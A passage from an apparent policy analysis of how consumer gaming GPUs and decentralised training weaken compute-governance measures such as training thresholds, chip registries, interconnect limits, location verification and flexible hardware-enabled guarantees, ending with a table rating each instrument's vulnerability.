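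Scher and colleagues largely accept this gap. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using already released models, and instead propose banning further training of those models above 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-thousandth of that limit.

Smaller unregistered clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The 14,000 RTX 5090s needed for a GPT-4-scale run equal about 5,900 H100-equivalents by TPP, while the 96 cards at Tsinghua equal well under 100.

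Sales records could help. The draft treaty asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 is 0.42 H100-equivalents, so an order of three would exceed that threshold if officials counted the whole order. Checking orders that small would affect many design studios and university departments, while checking orders of several dozen cards would be closer to the treaty's purpose.

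Better training methods would make any fixed limit obsolete. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the largest safe cluster shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 0.6 after three years, which is equivalent to between one and two RTX 5090s. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better AI algorithms, which would be much more intrusive than a chip registry.

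### Limiting the links between chips

Some proposals would build the controls into the chips. The "fixed set" design, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024, would give a chip fast connections to an approved group of other chips and slow connections to all others. A buyer could then use a few accelerators for ordinary work but not combine thousands for a large training run.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest enforcing such a limit by encrypting the links between chips, so that each chip could verify which others it was connected to. This might also make governments more willing to export chips, since they would have more control over how buyers used them.

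The design assumes that large-scale training needs fast links. One version would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second, which is 40 times the minimum connection speed for Pluralis-8B. The limit would have slowed the Tsinghua cluster considerably, since its first 24 cards could pool data at almost 20 gigabytes a second. But it would do little to stop low-communication training, and it would not stop work that fits inside one approved group.

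Gaming cards also fall outside the scheme unless it specifically covers them. They already lack NVLink, and buyers connect them with ordinary network equipment. A limit would also have to be built into the hardware, because the Tsinghua group got around Nvidia's software restrictions. Ansari classes these on-chip limits as speculative. No such chips exist, and nobody has published an analysis of which speed would block the largest training runs without harming other scientific computing.

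### Checking where chips are

Location verification is closer to deployment. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds over fibre must come from a chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may have caused the delay.

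*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding this function through a firmware update and placing servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari reviews, estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support the method.

In the US, the 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025) would require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of the Act becoming law. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) submitted in June 2026 would instead start with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that supporters expected the Act to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

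The Act's supporters stress how few requirements it would impose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that rules out interpreting it as requiring kill switches or geofencing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft chip-security bill that explicitly excludes consumer hardware.

Excluding gaming cards makes sense for a measure against smuggling. They are legal to sell almost everywhere, so a card's location would rarely reveal an offence, and collecting locations would mean tracking devices in millions of homes. But the exclusion also means that location verification would do nothing about gaming cards used in place of smuggled accelerators.

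### Programmable guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would offer the most control. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's instructions and data. It could certify how much computation a training run used, or block the chip from breaking agreed rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could disable itself permanently.

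A related idea, offline licensing, would make a chip slow down or stop unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. In one version, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

Aarne and colleagues estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. They would also have to withstand tampering by owners who physically hold the chips, which is harder than protecting customers from each other in a cloud data centre.

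### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an international flexHEG agreement could probably leave out consumer GPUs if governments and manufacturers make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to prevent stockpiling.

One of their reasons is that states and large companies would be caught if they used gaming cards on a large scale, and that major companies don't do so even now. Chinese firms have since bought the cards in bulk, so the claim about companies is out of date. But journalists noticed and reported those purchases, which supports the claim about detection.

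Aarne and Petrie also expect that there are too few consumer cards for anyone to build a dangerous stockpile. This looks doubtful, because a single year of Chinese purchases might be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's if one organisation held all the cards. The better argument is that an organisation buying that many cards would find it very hard to hide the purchases.

Puro-2B supports the exemption as far as training is concerned, since its training run used about 1/600 of the EU compute threshold. Luo and colleagues have published their data, code and model weights, so other groups can repeat the run, but repeating it many times does not produce a frontier model. Puro-2B is less reassuring about Aarne and Petrie's condition, because the existing limits on the cards' usefulness didn't stop the group from linking 96 of them.

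Inference on consumer cards is a more serious problem for the exemption. Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious users could run and fine-tune models on these cards, but expect them to have no access to the weights of powerful models, because flexHEGs would protect those weights. That holds only if developers keep the weights secret, since a guarantee processor in a data centre can't protect weights that anyone can download. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and the best open models that fit on one gaming card trail the frontier by roughly six to twelve months on Epoch AI's measures.

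Their remaining argument is practical and still holds despite this objection. Millions of uncontrolled cards are already in use, and governments could not realistically recall them. Restricting new cards would inconvenience ordinary buyers, while anyone wanting to misuse an open model could use an old card. The exemption therefore seems right, mainly because ending it would achieve little. Aarne and Petrie suggest random checks of distributors' sales records and perhaps a small tax on features such as fast networking, which would both affect large buyers more than gamers.

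### Training in many places at once

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation uses several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply the machines and no central organisation is in charge. Policy debates often confuse the two. Start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

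Distributed training mostly helps large companies, because it lets them draw electricity from several places. It creates few problems for regulators who know who those companies are. Decentralised training could spread capabilities to people who have never owned a large cluster. Kryś and colleagues consider it particularly suitable for post-training, which needs less communication than pre-training.

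Decentralised training could also remove governments' ability to shut a system down. Running an openly released model on a large scale still requires data centres, which a government can act against, but a network whose participants coordinate directly with each other has no such point of control. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Pluralis-8B still depended on machines that Pluralis ran. For now, the organisers of such runs are identifiable companies.

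A developer could also evade thresholds by dividing a training run among cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Detecting it would require the companies to share information, and Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly. Rahman (2026) models dispersed training, finds that it could pass existing thresholds at a higher cost, and proposes registries, memory-based thresholds and whistleblowing in response.

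Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that hardware controls have failed. New training methods change where a large model can be trained, but training it still takes just as much computation. They also see benefits in decentralisation, which could let people train models on private data without handing it over and could reduce the power of a few large companies.

### Is controlling hardware still worthwhile?

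Some critics consider compute governance futile. Mueller makes the broadest form of this argument, saying that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computers. The results for gaming cards support this view for fine-tuning, small models and private inference, where a single server is often enough. They support it much less for the largest training runs, because a government could notice someone assembling several hundred thousand gaming cards without knowing about every computer.

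Defenders of hardware controls answer that the quantity of hardware still decides who leads. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even if they spread it over many sites. Splitting a large project among smaller buildings doesn't make it cheap, and the fibre connections between them are also visible.

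More efficient training doesn't necessarily close the gap between developers using gaming cards and those with large accelerator clusters. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that it lets more developers reach a given capability but also lets the leading ones reach higher capabilities. If methods become three times as efficient, 96 gaming cards can do what used to take 288, and a company with 100,000 accelerators that learns of the improvement can do what used to take 300,000. The company keeps the same relative lead in effective computing power.

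This is a good argument about who leads, but it is less relevant to safety. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Reinforcement learning may also weaken the argument, since its rollouts can run on scattered machines. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the consequences of reinforcement learning were highly uncertain.

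Aarne and Petrie expect the developers with the most computing power to reach dangerous capabilities first, and to use their models to build defences before others catch up. These developers could, for example, find and repair software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. On this view, a control can succeed by delaying others, even if they eventually get around it with gaming cards.

How long these controls delay access to a capability depends on whether people must train a model themselves or can use published weights. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would come within reach of a run the size of Puro-2B's in about six years. Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold gives about three and a half to nine years. These estimates extrapolate a recent trend a long way, and a two-billion-parameter model may never be able to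 do everything a larger one can. If a developer publishes the weights of a similar model, though, the delay for people with gaming cards may be only months.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough even with more time. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay cheaper than any protection against them, and defenders may need years to secure systems that attackers can exploit immediately. Their objection is strongest for threats that require physical preparation, such as producing vaccines and protective equipment. For software, a delay of months could help, but only if someone uses it to fix vulnerabilities.

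### Which controls gaming cards weaken

The table's entries are judgements about how far commodity hardware weakens each instrument. They assume that location checks and flexHEGs exempt consumer cards. "Outside its scope" means the instrument would not cover the work even if it ran on accelerators.

| Instrument | Frontier pre-training | Small pre-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Inference |
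|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Slightly: the operations still count, but detection is harder | Outside its scope | Usually outside its scope | Partly: scattered rollouts are harder to detect | Outside its scope |
| Export controls on accelerators | Slightly: a run takes too many cards | Severely | Severely | Partly: rollouts can move to gaming cards | Severely for private use, partly for large services |
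| Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | Slightly: large clusters remain visible | Partly: 37 RTX 5090s stay below the limit | Severely: one server is enough | Partly: rollout machines can be far apart | Severely for private use |
| Fixed sets of linked chips | Partly: some training methods tolerate slow links | Severely | Outside its scope if one group is enough | Severely: rollouts need no fast links | Outside its scope if one group is enough |
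| Location verification | Slightly: gaming cards can't easily replace smuggled accelerators | Severely | Severely | Partly | Severely for private use |
| FlexHEGs | Slightly | Severely | Severely if the weights are public | Partly | Severely if the weights are public |
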